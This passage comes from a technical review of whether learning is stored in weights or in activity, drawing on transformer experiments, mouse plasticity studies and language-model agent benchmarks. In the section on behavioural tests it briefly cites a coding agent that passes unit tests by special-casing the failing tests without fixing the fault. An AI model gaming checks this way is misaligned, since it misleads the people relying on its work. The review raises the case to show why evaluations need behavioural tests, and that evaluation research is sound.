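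The log odds convert to a weight between 0 and 1, and the predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. If the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.25, the prediction after 60 heads in 100 tosses is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65.

With only those three fitted numbers for each set-up, the model predicted the transformers' outputs closely, including in conditions left out of the fitting. Across 72 combinations of network and task settings, it explained 97% of the variance on average in regression and agreed with 92% of outputs in classification. In the urn task, the average rank correlation was 0.97. The model also correctly predicted that the time before a network shifts to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

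This is an impressive success for behavioural methods, and it required no access to the weights. It did require detailed knowledge of the training, because the memorising predictor is calculated from the list of training tasks and the formula also uses the length of training. Wurgaft and colleagues note that two predictors accounted for nearly all the behaviour in these tasks but may not do so elsewhere, and that they fitted the model only to sequences from the training tasks. They also acknowledge that the link they assume between compressed size and difficulty for a transformer is crude.

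### Two circuits that can pass the same test

Even clear success on unfamiliar tasks does not show which mechanism produced it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence was generated by a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. They varied the number of different chains used in training.

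A network can approach this task by counting symbols or by counting pairs of neighbouring symbols. In the sequence A B A B A C A, B makes up two sevenths of the symbols but follows A two times out of three, so counting pairs gives a much better prediction of the next symbol. A network can use either kind of count to predict directly, which works for any chain, or to identify a chain from training and recall its probabilities. Gibson and colleagues found all four of these strategies, at different points in training and with different numbers of chains.

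With fewer than about 94 training chains, the networks memorised. Above that number, they first learned to generalise by counting pairs, and many later drifted into memorising. The time before this drift grew so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues estimate it would never happen above about 7,000. Near 94 chains, the outcome depended on chance. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starting weights, some soon learned to generalise and others still had not after 50,000 training steps. A tester could not have worked out from the training distribution which kind of network they had.

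Gibson and colleagues then examined the networks' internals by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The generalising networks used an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them. The memorising networks used a "task recognition head", which encodes every neighbouring pair of symbols, averages the codes into a single "task vector" that identifies the chain, and uses this vector to retrieve the stored probabilities. When the researchers copied the task vector from one chain's sequence into a network processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain.

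A task recognition head can also pass the novel-task test, although it failed in the cases described so far. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that contained only this circuit. A chain over ten symbols has 100 transition probabilities. When the task vector could hold about that many numbers and the training chains were diverse enough, the network predicted unfamiliar chains nearly optimally. With few training chains, it memorised them even when the vector was large enough. Good predictions on new chains are therefore not enough to infer an induction head.

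The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 are specific to this set-up. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the lower threshold roughly doubled, even with the same architecture and training chains. Giving the network a direct signal of which chain it was processing sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold.

### The case for behavioural tests

This does not make behavioural testing a poor substitute for looking inside an agent. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that evaluations of AI agents focus too much on scores and too little on how agents behave. In one of their examples, two coding agents score equally because both pass every unit test. One has written special cases for the tests that were failing, while the other has repaired the underlying fault. Inspecting the edits or testing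 the code on new inputs would distinguish them.

They define M as the score and φ as a property of interest, such as an agent's strategy. If two policies have the same M but different φ, the score does not identify the property. A good behavioural test B, calculated from what the agents do, must give different results whenever φ differs. The ring experiment fits this description well, because accuracy during practice was the same across groups, while the tests with new and familiar pictures revealed their different strategies.

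Cherep and colleagues recommend changing one feature of an environment at a time. They did this in earlier work on web shopping and found that AI agents responded far more strongly than people to prices, ratings and nudges. They regard the study of internal mechanisms as complementary, since a finding about a circuit is often hard to translate into a claim about what an agent will do in a new setting, which is usually what someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs. They also take from animal research the lesson that failing to detect an ability does not prove its absence. For example, a tester who gave the frozen grid network only interleaved examples would have seen 23.3% correct and might have concluded that it could not combine colours with animals.

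Their definition treats φ as a property of a policy, which also explains why the location of learning is different. The coding agents differ somewhere in their possible behaviour, so a clever enough test can find the difference. But by the general argument, an agent that changes its weights and one that changes only its state can have identical policies, in which case B must be the same for both.

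### What architecture and training history add

A tester who knows how an agent works can rule out many of these alternatives. Suppose a network receives one picture at a time and keeps no activity between pictures. If its answers improve over a hundred pictures, its weights must have changed, because it has nowhere else to store the evidence. (Freezing the weights allows the opposite conclusion, and the next section deals with it as an experiment in its own right.)

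The forgetting that Russin and colleagues observed can be attributed just as firmly to changes in the weights. Their transformer starts afresh with each input, and every input contains all the study examples. If the network answers a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, with exactly the same input, only the weights can have changed. This would not follow for a recurrent network that carried activity over from one question to the next.

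Training history supports weaker conclusions, which depend on which alternatives are possible. If an agent must be either the network that learned only in its weights or the frozen network meta-trained on blocked tasks, one blocked, rule-like task is enough to tell them apart, since the first forgets the earlier category and the second classifies about 99% of new items correctly. If the agent might instead be a frozen network with some other training history, forgetting the earlier category is no longer decisive, because something like the leaky unit could cause it.

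The number of training tasks and the length of training are a good guide to whether a network memorises or generalises, unless either is near a threshold. In that case, testing the network on novel tasks can settle which strategy it uses. Researchers still have to intervene on the network to find out which circuit carries out that strategy.

An experimenter controls an hour or so of a person's practice and knows little about the years before it. That hour can be enough to predict strategy, as the ring experiment showed. Russin and colleagues predict that people will learn the rotated grid better from interleaved examples, which the original human study did not test. If so, this would support the idea that people fall back on a slower kind of learning when no familiar rule fits. As with the fast and slow processes in Collins's model, the result would not show where either kind of learning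 is stored.

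## Freezing weights, resetting state and blocking plasticity

To find out where an agent stores what it has learned, an experimenter can interfere with the agent. This takes a few lines of code in an artificial network, but in an animal it requires drugs, genetic manipulation or light, and much of the difficulty is working out exactly what these have changed.

### Four interventions on the bandit

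Systems A and B from earlier both follow a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2. A stores its estimate of each arm in a weight, and B stores it in the activity of a gated unit. A mixed learner, C, keeps one estimate of each arm in a weight and another in a unit, updates both by the same rule and predicts their average. Every estimate starts at 0.5. After five wins in a row on the left arm, all three agents predict 0.84 for that arm and 0.5 for the untried right arm, and their choices do not distinguish them. The table shows what each would predict for the left arm if an experimenter intervened at this point.

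| Intervention | A (weights) | B (state) | C (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights, then let the left arm lose five times | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Reset the state to its starting value | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Copy the state into a network with the original weights | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Silence all the units briefly, then release them | 0.84 | 0 | 0.42 |

Freezing and resetting test different things. Freezing the weights stops A from learning anything new but leaves its old estimate in place, so A keeps favouring the left arm however often that arm loses. Resetting the state erases B's estimate, but B can relearn it from five more wins. To test whether an agent can learn without weight changes, the experimenter should freeze its weights before a new bandit begins, as Wang and colleagues did.

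Copying the state gives the most convincing evidence. If a network that has never been run on this bandit prefers the left arm as soon as it receives B's activity, that activity must have carried the information. A failure after a reset is more ambiguous, because the reset may have put the network into a state that never occurred in training and disrupted it in other ways. However, copying needs a recipient with compatible weights, because B's activity might be useless to a network trained from a different random initialisation.

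Silencing is the easiest of the four to misread. While the units are silent, A, B and C all predict 0 for both arms and can only guess, so a drop in performance doesn't show where the estimate is stored. After the release, A's estimate returns as soon as its input does, whereas B has lost its estimate and has to start again. But B would recover too if units that the experimenter hadn't silenced kept a copy.

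The effect of freezing weights depends on when the experimenter does it. If the experimenter froze a network like B before meta-training, it would probably never become good at bandits. B needs weight changes while it is becoming skilled but not afterwards, whereas A needs them on every pull. A biologist who can stop synapses from changing can look for this difference without measuring any synapses.

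### Blocking plasticity in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues ran this test on mice (*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, 2023). They chose the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex behind the eyes, because its neurons were known to carry value signals and its synapses were known to change during reward learning.

On each trial, a mouse licked one of two spouts. A program loaded a drop of water into one spout with 60% probability and the other with 10%, or used 52.5% and 17.5%. The side with the higher probability switched every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Unlike in an ordinary bandit task, a drop stayed in the spout until the mouse collected it, so a neglected spout became steadily more likely to hold water. After eight licks in a row at a 60% spout, the 10% spout has a 61% chance of holding water and is briefly the better choice.

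Over weeks of daily sessions, the mice learned to base their choices on recent rewards. Hattori and colleagues predicted each choice from the rewards and choices on the previous five trials, plus a constant bias towards one side. They measured how much a mouse relied on reward history by how much the past rewards improved the prediction.

They also trained recurrent networks on the same task. The weights changed only at the end of each 500-trial session, so any adjustment to a switch in mid-session had to come from the networks' activity. The networks learned to follow the rewards too. The methods section explains that updating the weights after every trial would have led the networks to learn through their weights instead, so the training schedule determined where they learned. The networks are useful for comparison because they show how a state-based learner behaves on the task, but they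 are not evidence that mice learn the same way. Unlike the mice, the networks came to alternate between the spouts, which takes advantage of the accumulating water.

Many synapses need an enzyme called CaMKII to strengthen. Hattori and colleagues used a virus to make orbitofrontal neurons produce a CaMKII inhibitor that works only under blue light. The inhibitor prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact, so it comes close to freezing the weights, at least for one kind of change in one part of the brain. In brain slices, the light stopped synapses from growing in response to stimulation.

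Five mice received this treatment for three seconds after every choice, throughout 30 sessions. Five littermates received the same light and a virus without the inhibitor. The groups did equally well for the first five sessions. After that, the treated mice still improved, but more slowly. They chose the better side less often than their littermates and relied less on reward history, and their strategy took longer to settle.

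Another five mice trained without the block until their behaviour had been stable for a week, which took at least 17 days. Hattori and colleagues then used the blue light to apply the block every other day, for ten days with the block and ten without. They detected no difference between the two conditions, and on blocked days the mice still followed the water from side to side.

In a third experiment, Hattori and colleagues silenced the area in six expert mice by using red light to excite its inhibitory neurons. They did this on a random 13% or so of trials, from shortly after one choice until the next, roughly 6.5 to 9 seconds. On those trials, the mice largely stopped relying on reward history and fell back on a preference for one side, which was unrelated to recent rewards and drifted slowly over days. Their choices did not become more erratic. Silencing only one hemisphere had a similar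 effect, and the direction of the preference did not depend on which hemisphere it was, so the mice were not simply losing control of one side of the tongue. Mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no change. When the researchers silenced 30% of the units in their trained networks just before a choice, the networks also relied less on history and more on a fixed bias.

### Why the pattern points to activity

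If the synapses whose plasticity was blocked had instead stored the current value of each spout, an expert mouse would have kept whatever preference it had at the start of a blocked session. Once that preference was wrong, the mouse would have stayed at the wrong spout for the rest of the session, because the program postponed each switch until the mouse had chosen the better side on at least half of the last 60 trials. Five mice are enough to detect a failure that large, though they might not reveal a small contribution from synaptic change.

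CaMKII-dependent strengthening in the area mattered while the mice were becoming experts. Once they were experts, they still needed activity there but, as far as the experiment could tell, no longer needed the strengthening. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory of the prefrontal cortex predicts this pattern.

The mice's choices alone could not have established this conclusion. Hattori and colleagues fitted much the same equations to the mice and the networks, with a delta rule for the chosen side and gradual forgetting for the other. The equations described the overall behaviour of both well.

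Synaptic changes could also explain this kind of behaviour. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model for a similar task, in which the better option also switches. Each synapse is either weak or strong, and the proportion of strong ones is the estimate of an option's value. Suppose an option has 100 synapses, 50 of them strong. If a reward makes a fifth of the weak synapses strong, 60 are strong and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the next choice goes unrewarded and a fifth of the strong synapses become weak, 48 remain strong and the estimate falls to 0.48. This is a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2. In a more elaborate version, how readily the synapses change also depends on past rewards, so the learning rate itself can adjust. The block on plasticity counts against such a model in expert mice, provided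 that the synapses in question are in the orbitofrontal cortex and need CaMKII to change.

### What the mouse experiments leave open

Blocking CaMKII in the orbitofrontal cortex leaves open the possibility that the mice still learned through synaptic changes. Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that forms of plasticity without CaMKII could have contributed, such as brief changes in how much neurotransmitter a neuron releases. These changes may last long enough to link one choice to the next, since a mouse made a new choice about every eight seconds. Their checks on the inhibitor measured the growth of synapses, so synapses may still have weakened. The block also covered only one area, so the values could have been stored in synapses elsewhere, with the orbitofrontal cortex needed only to apply them to the choice.

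The silencing results give some reason to take this last possibility seriously. The mice's reliance on reward history largely recovered on the trials after a silenced one. If the activity of those neurons had been the only record of recent rewards, silencing them for several seconds should have erased it, as it erased B's estimate in the table. So either the silencing was incomplete or something else preserved the record, perhaps activity in another area or synapses in this one that do not need CaMKII.

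However, silencing the area only during the interval between trials also weakened reliance on history at the next choice, even though the silencing ended at least two seconds before that choice. Activity during the interval therefore seems to help carry the values forward, even if a copy survives elsewhere. Hattori and colleagues expect the area to work with other areas that maintain and update values.

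They also recorded activity in the area of seven mice throughout training. Decoders could recover value signals from this activity, but for the reasons given earlier, that alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that two of the three signals they looked for became clearer with training, and their strength rose and fell with the mouse's reliance on reward history. The third signal, the difference in value between left and right, should drive the choice most directly, but it grew stronger in the networks and not in the mice.

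In a check for side effects after 30 sessions of blocked plasticity, orbitofrontal neurons fired normally, which is reassuring. They also coded value normally, although the theory suggests that coding should be weaker in an animal whose outer loop has been impaired. The comparison involved one treated mouse and one control, so it is weak evidence.

Even if a complete block on synaptic change left a memory intact, the memory could be stored in each neuron's gain, which is how steeply its output rises with its input, rather than in ongoing activity. *Gain modulation of probabilistic selection without synaptic relearning* (Köksal-Ersöz, Chossat and Lavigne, 2025) simulates a memory of this kind. The model has ten units that form a path with a fork, and a stronger connection favours one branch. Punishment lowers the gain of the units active at the time, while the learned connection strengths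 stay the same. After moderate punishment on the favoured branch, the next run took the two branches about equally often, 41% and 39% of the time. After strong punishment, the next run never took the punished branch. Nobody has shown that mice solve the spout task this way, but a memory stored in gain would survive both a block on plasticity and a brief silencing, which is consistent with the results in expert mice.

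### Learned rules in rat prefrontal activity

If synaptic change builds a fast learning process in prefrontal activity, the dynamics of that activity should change as an animal masters a new kind of task. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in four rats in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*. The rats ran through a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. At first, each port gave food with a probability that depended only on the current block of trials, and the rats did well by going where they had recently found food. The rule then changed so that every further visit within the same patch lowered the chance of reward there, and moving to another patch restored it.

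Within about a week, the rats adopted a new strategy. They would leave the best patch, briefly visit a poorer one and return, often even when the poorer one had just given them food. A delta rule alone would tend to keep them where they had just been fed.

Sun and colleagues recorded from 70 to 500 neurons a day in the medial prefrontal cortex and decoded a signal of how strongly the activity favoured leaving the current patch. On the first day of the new rule, finding food on arrival in a patch lowered this signal, as expected if a rat stays where it has just been rewarded. Days later, the signal rose after the first visit even when the rat had found food, as if it expected the patch to run down. In three of the four rats, the signal also came to drop sharply on the way into a patch that had had time to recover, before the rat found out whether there was any food. The strength with which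 individual neurons coded value hardly changed on average, but the activity of the whole group evolved differently from moment to moment.

This shows the update rule itself changing with experience, which decoding a value at one time would not show. Sun and colleagues suggest that such reorganised activity could change how an animal learns without continual synaptic modification. But they did not manipulate the area in this study, and they note that they did not directly probe synaptic mechanisms. If synapses in another region updated the values by the new rule and passed the results on, the prefrontal recordings could look the same. The rats would need a test like the one on expert mice, in which plasticity is blocked after the animals have learned the rule.

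### Resetting language-model agents

Experimenters have much better access to agents built on language models. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most such agents keep fixed weights once in use because continual training is costly and complex. Their experience accumulates in the context window, and often in notes or files that they save and read again later. A file is neither a weight nor an activation, but it is treated here as part of the state because it can affect the model only after the agent loads it into the context. A reset that clears the conversation but leaves the files is therefore incomplete.

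The reset test has become a standard measurement. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define an agent's gain as its reward with everything it has accumulated minus the reward of the same agent when it meets each problem afresh. Comparing an agent with itself matters because rising scores might only mean that the later problems were easier, and high ones that the underlying model was strong to begin with. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

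normalised gain = (reward with state − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

An agent that scores 0.40 out of a possible 1 when reset each time and 0.55 when not reset has a normalised gain of 25%. The best agent tested, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model that kept its whole history in context, had a gain of 25.4% across six fields, including database queries and disease forecasting. The gain fell to 18.2% when the same model maintained a notepad instead.

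The measured effect of a reset can depend on when performance is measured. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. The agents either kept their conversation and files from problem to problem or began each problem with a new session and an empty workspace. The weights never changed. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale when they kept their state. At the deadline the difference was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with their state kept. Comparing only the final solutions would have shown little sign of learning, although every agent reached its first working solution sooner when it kept its state.

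Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. The reset also removes several things, including old code that an agent can reuse without having drawn any lesson from it. To separate the effect of lessons from that of reused code, Qin and colleagues varied the notes that agents carried over, which contained the agent's own insights, shuffled insights or none. Relevant insights changed how the agents started and searched but did not reliably improve the final result.

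Copying works unusually well in these agents because their notes are in plain language. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for the company that makes the memory system, had two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, work through 97 simulated banking requests and save rules about what to do. They then fixed each set of rules and gave it to the other model. Mistral's success rate rose 22 percentage points above its level without memory, and Claude's rose about 7. Activations could not have been moved between two such different networks in this way. Some of the rules came from being shown the correct steps after a failure, and the second model faced the same 97 requests, so the notes passed on answers as well as general lessons. This matters little for locating the adaptation, because the receiving model's weights were the same with and without the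 notes, so the notes must account for the improvement.

### An agent that learns in both places

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, built real counterparts of A, B and C. They used one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a software library, operating apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. The agent attempted the tasks one after another and was scored on each before learning from it. Some versions kept records of past attempts in the context. Others used reinforcement learning after each round of attempts to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. The rest did both.

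Without any adaptation, the model solved 28.8% of the tasks on average. With frozen weights and the best way of choosing which attempts to keep, it solved 49.4%, and all of that improvement must have come through the context. It solved 37.0% with reinforcement learning alone and 51.6% with the two combined.

They then took agents that had learned in both ways and removed one part at a time. Removing the saved attempts while keeping the adapter corresponds to resetting the state. Giving the saved attempts to a model with its original weights corresponds to copying the state. On the software library, one such agent solved 43.8% of the tasks when intact, 32.1% with only its adapter and 23.6% with only its saved attempts. The unadapted model had averaged 13.4% on these tasks in the main runs. Relative to that rough baseline, the adapter alone adds about 19 points, the saved attempts alone about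 10 and both together about 30, so the two contributions are nearly additive, as they are in C.

In the app setting, the saved attempts alone preserved most of the agent's performance, while the adapter alone did worse than the unadapted model. Yet the complete agent did better than the saved attempts alone. A plausible explanation is that the adapter, which was trained with past attempts in view, had learned how to use them and was of little use without them. Removing one part therefore doesn't always measure how much that part had stored. These figures also come from one agent per setting and memory policy, tested on tasks it had already seen, so the parts may have partly stored solutions to particular tasks.

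Mirtaheri and colleagues also examined how the agents behaved while they worked, and this behaviour did not reliably show where the learning had taken place. Agents that learned through context soon stopped consulting the apps' documentation, while agents that learned through their weights consulted it about as often as the unadapted model. In the database setting, the context learners also began to submit answers without first running a query. But agents whose weights were trained by a second method, self-distillation, also ran fewer queries there, with nothing saved in their context. In self-distillation, the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see a successful attempt or feedback on its own attempt. An observer who took skipped queries as a sign of learning in context would have been wrong about these agents, and could have discovered the mistake by clearing the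 context and running the task again.

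## Networks in which activations act as weights

Clearing an agent's context shows where it learned only if we know which numbers belong to the context and which to the weights. This is easy for a language model with a trained adapter, because the software stores the two separately. In some other networks, the temporary activations include a matrix that multiplies later inputs, as a layer of weights does. Even someone who can read every number in such a network may be unsure which ones to call weights.

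### How linear attention builds a matrix

An attention layer multiplies each token by three trained matrices to produce three vectors: a key, a value and a query. ("Value" here has nothing to do with reward.) The layer takes the dot product of the current token's query q with each key in the context, which measures how well the two match. It then adds up the corresponding values, giving more weight to better matches. Standard transformers first apply the softmax, which turns the matches into positive shares that add up to one. The simplest form of linear attention leaves this out, so the output is

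y = Σ_j v_j (k_j · q).

The query is the same in every term, so we can take it outside the sum. If kᵀ is the key written as a row, then

y = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q = Mq.

Each product v_j k_jᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. M starts at zero, and each new token changes it:

M becomes M + vkᵀ.

The bandit gives a two-dimensional example. Let the key be (1, 0) for a pull of the left arm and (0, 1) for the right, and let the value be (r, 1), where r is the outcome. Suppose three pulls of the left arm give 1, 1 and 0, and one pull of the right arm gives 1. The top row of M is (2, 1), which counts the wins on each arm, and the bottom row is (3, 1), which counts the pulls. Multiplying M by the query (1, 0) gives the first column, (2, 3), which means two wins in three pulls. A later fixed layer can turn this into (2 + 1)/(3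 + 2) = 0.6, the Bayesian estimate.

The trained matrices do not change, so by the usual definition this is learning in the state. Yet M acts as a weight matrix, taking an arm as input and returning its record. Its update is also strictly associative, because each entry grows by the product of the activity at the two ends of a connection. The numbers it stores are still the counts that a Bayesian learner needs. If a token arrived every second instead of every pull, the bottom row would count seconds, and dividing the top row by the bottom row would give rates of reward.

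The example works because the two keys are at right angles. A third arm would need a key such as (0.6, 0.8), which partly matches both of the others. One win on it would add 0.6 to both the left arm's wins and its pulls, changing the left arm's record to (2.6, 3.6). Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that keys of d numbers allow at most d associations without this kind of interference. Standard attention avoids the limit by storing every key and value separately, but this makes its memory grow with the context.

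### Fast weights and self-modifying networks

Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention is equivalent, apart from a normalising step, to a design from the early 1990s. In that design, a slow network learns by gradient descent how to change the weights of a second, fast network as inputs arrive. In linear attention, the three trained matrices are the slow weights and M holds the fast ones. Schlag and colleagues also cite an earlier source for the general idea, a 1981 proposal by Christoph von der Malsburg that combined stable connection strengths with fast ones that depend on context.

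They also changed the update so that the network can correct an association instead of only adding to it. The network first reads out the value that M currently gives for the key, Mk, and then moves it towards the new value:

M becomes M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ.

For the bandit, let the value be the outcome r, so that M is a single row with one estimate per arm. After a pull of the left arm, the left estimate V becomes V + β(r − V), and the right estimate stays the same because its entry in the key is 0. This is the delta rule, with the key acting as the gate that system B needed. The slow weights compute β from the input, so the learning rate can change from token to token. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes the correcting rule as having feedback that the additive rule lacks, because it uses the existing fast weights to compute the next change.

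Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, applied the idea to meta-RL in a system called MetODS. At each time step, MetODS combines its observation, last action and last reward into an activity pattern v. It passes v through a matrix W of changeable connections, then adds to each connection the product of the activity at its two ends, scaled by a coefficient for that connection. It can repeat both operations several times before acting, mixing in earlier results. The outer loop trains the scaling and mixing coefficients and the input and output layers. These all stay fixed at test time, and only W carries information from one step to the next.

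A version of MetODS with 20 neurons solved a form of Harlow's task perfectly, learning from the first choice which of two options to prefer. In random mazes where the agent could see only a three-by-three patch, MetODS collected an average reward of 86.5 in 100 steps, compared with 77.7 for RL² and 15.0 for MAML, which meta-trains starting weights for quick gradient descent. The spread around the MetODS and RL² averages was over 46, so the lead over RL² is modest.

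MetODS fits the standard description of a frozen recurrent network, h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t; θ), if h is the matrix W and θ is everything the outer loop trained. It also fits the description of a network that learns by changing its connections. A matrix-valued state also weakens the argument from capacity, because twenty units have 20 activity values at any moment but 400 weights between them.

### Gradient descent from layer to layer

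A frozen transformer can also correct errors as information passes up through its layers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a simple construction for regression, where the context contains inputs x_i with targets y_i and the network must predict the target for a new input. One step of gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model y = Wx changes W by

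ΔW = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − Wx_i)x_iᵀ,

where N is the number of examples and η the learning rate. If W starts at zero, this is just (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ, a sum of value-key products with the targets as values and the inputs as keys. A single linear attention layer therefore computes the prediction after one step.

For a second step, the next layer needs the errors left by the first, so in this construction each layer subtracts its prediction from every target in the context. Suppose the examples are an input of 1 with a target of 2 and an input of 2 with a target of 4, and η/N is 0.1. The first layer acts as if the model's weight were 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, which leaves targets of 1 and 2. The second adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5, for a weight of 1.5. Over three layers, the prediction for a new input of 3 goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6. The weight is implicit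 in the remaining errors that the network passes on, and no unit stores it explicitly.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems without specifying a method for solving them. Its loss matched that of one gradient descent step, its predictions were almost the same as that step's, and averaging its weights with the hand-built ones did not change the loss. Deeper trained networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

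### Temporal-difference learning from layer to layer

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of error because a reward may come long after the situation that led to it. The value of a situation is the total reward expected from then on, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each further step. Temporal-difference (TD) learning compares the current estimate of this value with the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. It resembles the delta rule, except that part of the target is an estimate.

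Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer with linear attention can do this in its forward pass. The context is a record of n moves, and φ_j is a list of numbers describing situation j. The output of layer l is the same as if the network estimated values as w_l · φ, with w_0 = 0 and

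w_{l+1} = w_l + (α/n) Σ_j (R_{j+1} + γw_l · φ_{j+1} − w_l · φ_j)φ_j.

Here α is a step size, R_{j+1} is the reward after situation j, and the term in brackets is the TD error. One row of the network's activity starts as the list of rewards, and each layer turns it into the list of current TD errors, which the next layer uses. As with gradient descent, the network represents w only implicitly.

Suppose situation A leads to B with no reward, and B leads to the end with a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and let each layer make a full correction. After one layer, the values of A and B are 0 and 1. A's value becomes 0.9 only after the second layer, because each layer updates A using B's value from the previous layer. Value spreads back one move per layer, so the reward takes ten layers to affect the value of a situation ten moves away.

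To test whether training would produce this solution, Wang, Blaser and colleagues generated 4,000 random tasks and trained a three-layer transformer, in which all layers share the same weights, to estimate values. The learned matrices closely matched the hand-built ones, apart from scaling. A transformer can also run another method, called residual gradient, but training did not produce it. The outer loop that trained the network also used TD learning, the same kind of rule the network learned to run. The result depended on variety in the tasks, and the inner TD algorithm did not appear when every task had the same transitions or used the same numbers to describe its situations.

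The theory behind this result is less complete than the experiment. Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that, for one layer, once training reaches a certain family of solutions, it stays there on average. They didn't prove that training reaches that family. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the TD solution is one of the global minimisers of the training loss. Other minimisers might exist, and the proof doesn't show that training finds this one.

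Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extended the construction to the softmax attention used in practice. Each layer updates the estimated value of every situation in the record directly:

v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + α Σ_k δ_k K(s_{k−1}, s),

where δ_k is the TD error on move k, and K is the share of attention that situation s gives to the situation where that move began. An error in one situation therefore changes the estimates for similar ones. There is no longer even an implicit weight vector of fixed length. The guarantee that the estimates converge on the true values has a demanding condition: each situation must give more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to itself, which is 95% when γ is 0.9. Xie, Chen and colleagues also proved that this solution minimises a training loss, and their experiments produced it by training.

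A transformer that generates intermediate steps can make its weight vector explicit. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction in which a single frozen layer computes w_1, appends it to its own context, and reads it back to compute w_2. The process then repeats, so extra steps replace extra layers. The error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the amount of data in the context.

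### Do language models work this way?

These constructions prove what a frozen transformer can do, and the training experiments show that small networks sometimes do it, mostly with simplified attention and on tasks chosen to suit the algorithm. Neither establishes what a trained language model does with its prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues conjectured that language models use similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process and thought other mechanisms might also produce in-context learning. Wang, Blaser and colleagues note that they studied only how values are estimated, not how actions are chosen, and tested no large environments.

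Other trained transformers work differently. The ones Gibson and colleagues studied looked up earlier occurrences of a symbol or retrieved a stored task, and those studied by Fang and Rajan cached partial answers. There is no obvious reason why a language model trained on a huge variety of text would use one algorithm for all of it.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a claim that covers far more transformers, but it is a claim about equivalence rather than mechanism. In a transformer block, the output of attention goes into an ordinary feedforward network. Let a be the attention output for some token without the context, a′ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. The block gives the same output if we delete the context and add to W the matrix

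ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. To check this, multiply ΔW by a. The result is W(a′ − a), exactly the difference that the context made. (Blocks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, also need a change to a bias.)

The patch is different for each token. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged and the context changes one token's output from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Then ΔW has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the bottom left corner. This patch has no effect on a second token whose output is (0, 1). If the context changes that output to (0, 3), its patch has a 2 in the bottom right corner instead. In linear attention, by contrast, the same matrix M applies to every query.

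Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware never computes these patches. They show that, as tokens arrive, the successive patches can be written as gradient descent, but acknowledge that any sequence of additions can be written this way if the loss is chosen to suit. The equivalence holds even for prompts that contain no task and for networks with random weights, so finding an implicit weight change isn't evidence that a network has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues recover gradient descent on an actual regression task only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, though they report that the implicit changes track fine-tuning in experiments on linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis and suggests language models for future work.

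### Where the numbers are

At least three criteria can separate weights from state: where a system stores what it learns, how often that store changes, and where the update rule came from. The same store can count as weights under one criterion and as state under another.

| System | Where it stores what it learns | When the store changes | Source of the update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in ordinary training | Trained weights | Every training step | Engineers |
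| Frozen bandit network | Recurrent activity | Every pull | Training |
| Linear attention | Matrix M, or a list of keys and values | Every token | Engineers, with trained keys and values |
| MetODS | Matrix W | Every time step | Engineers, with trained coefficients |
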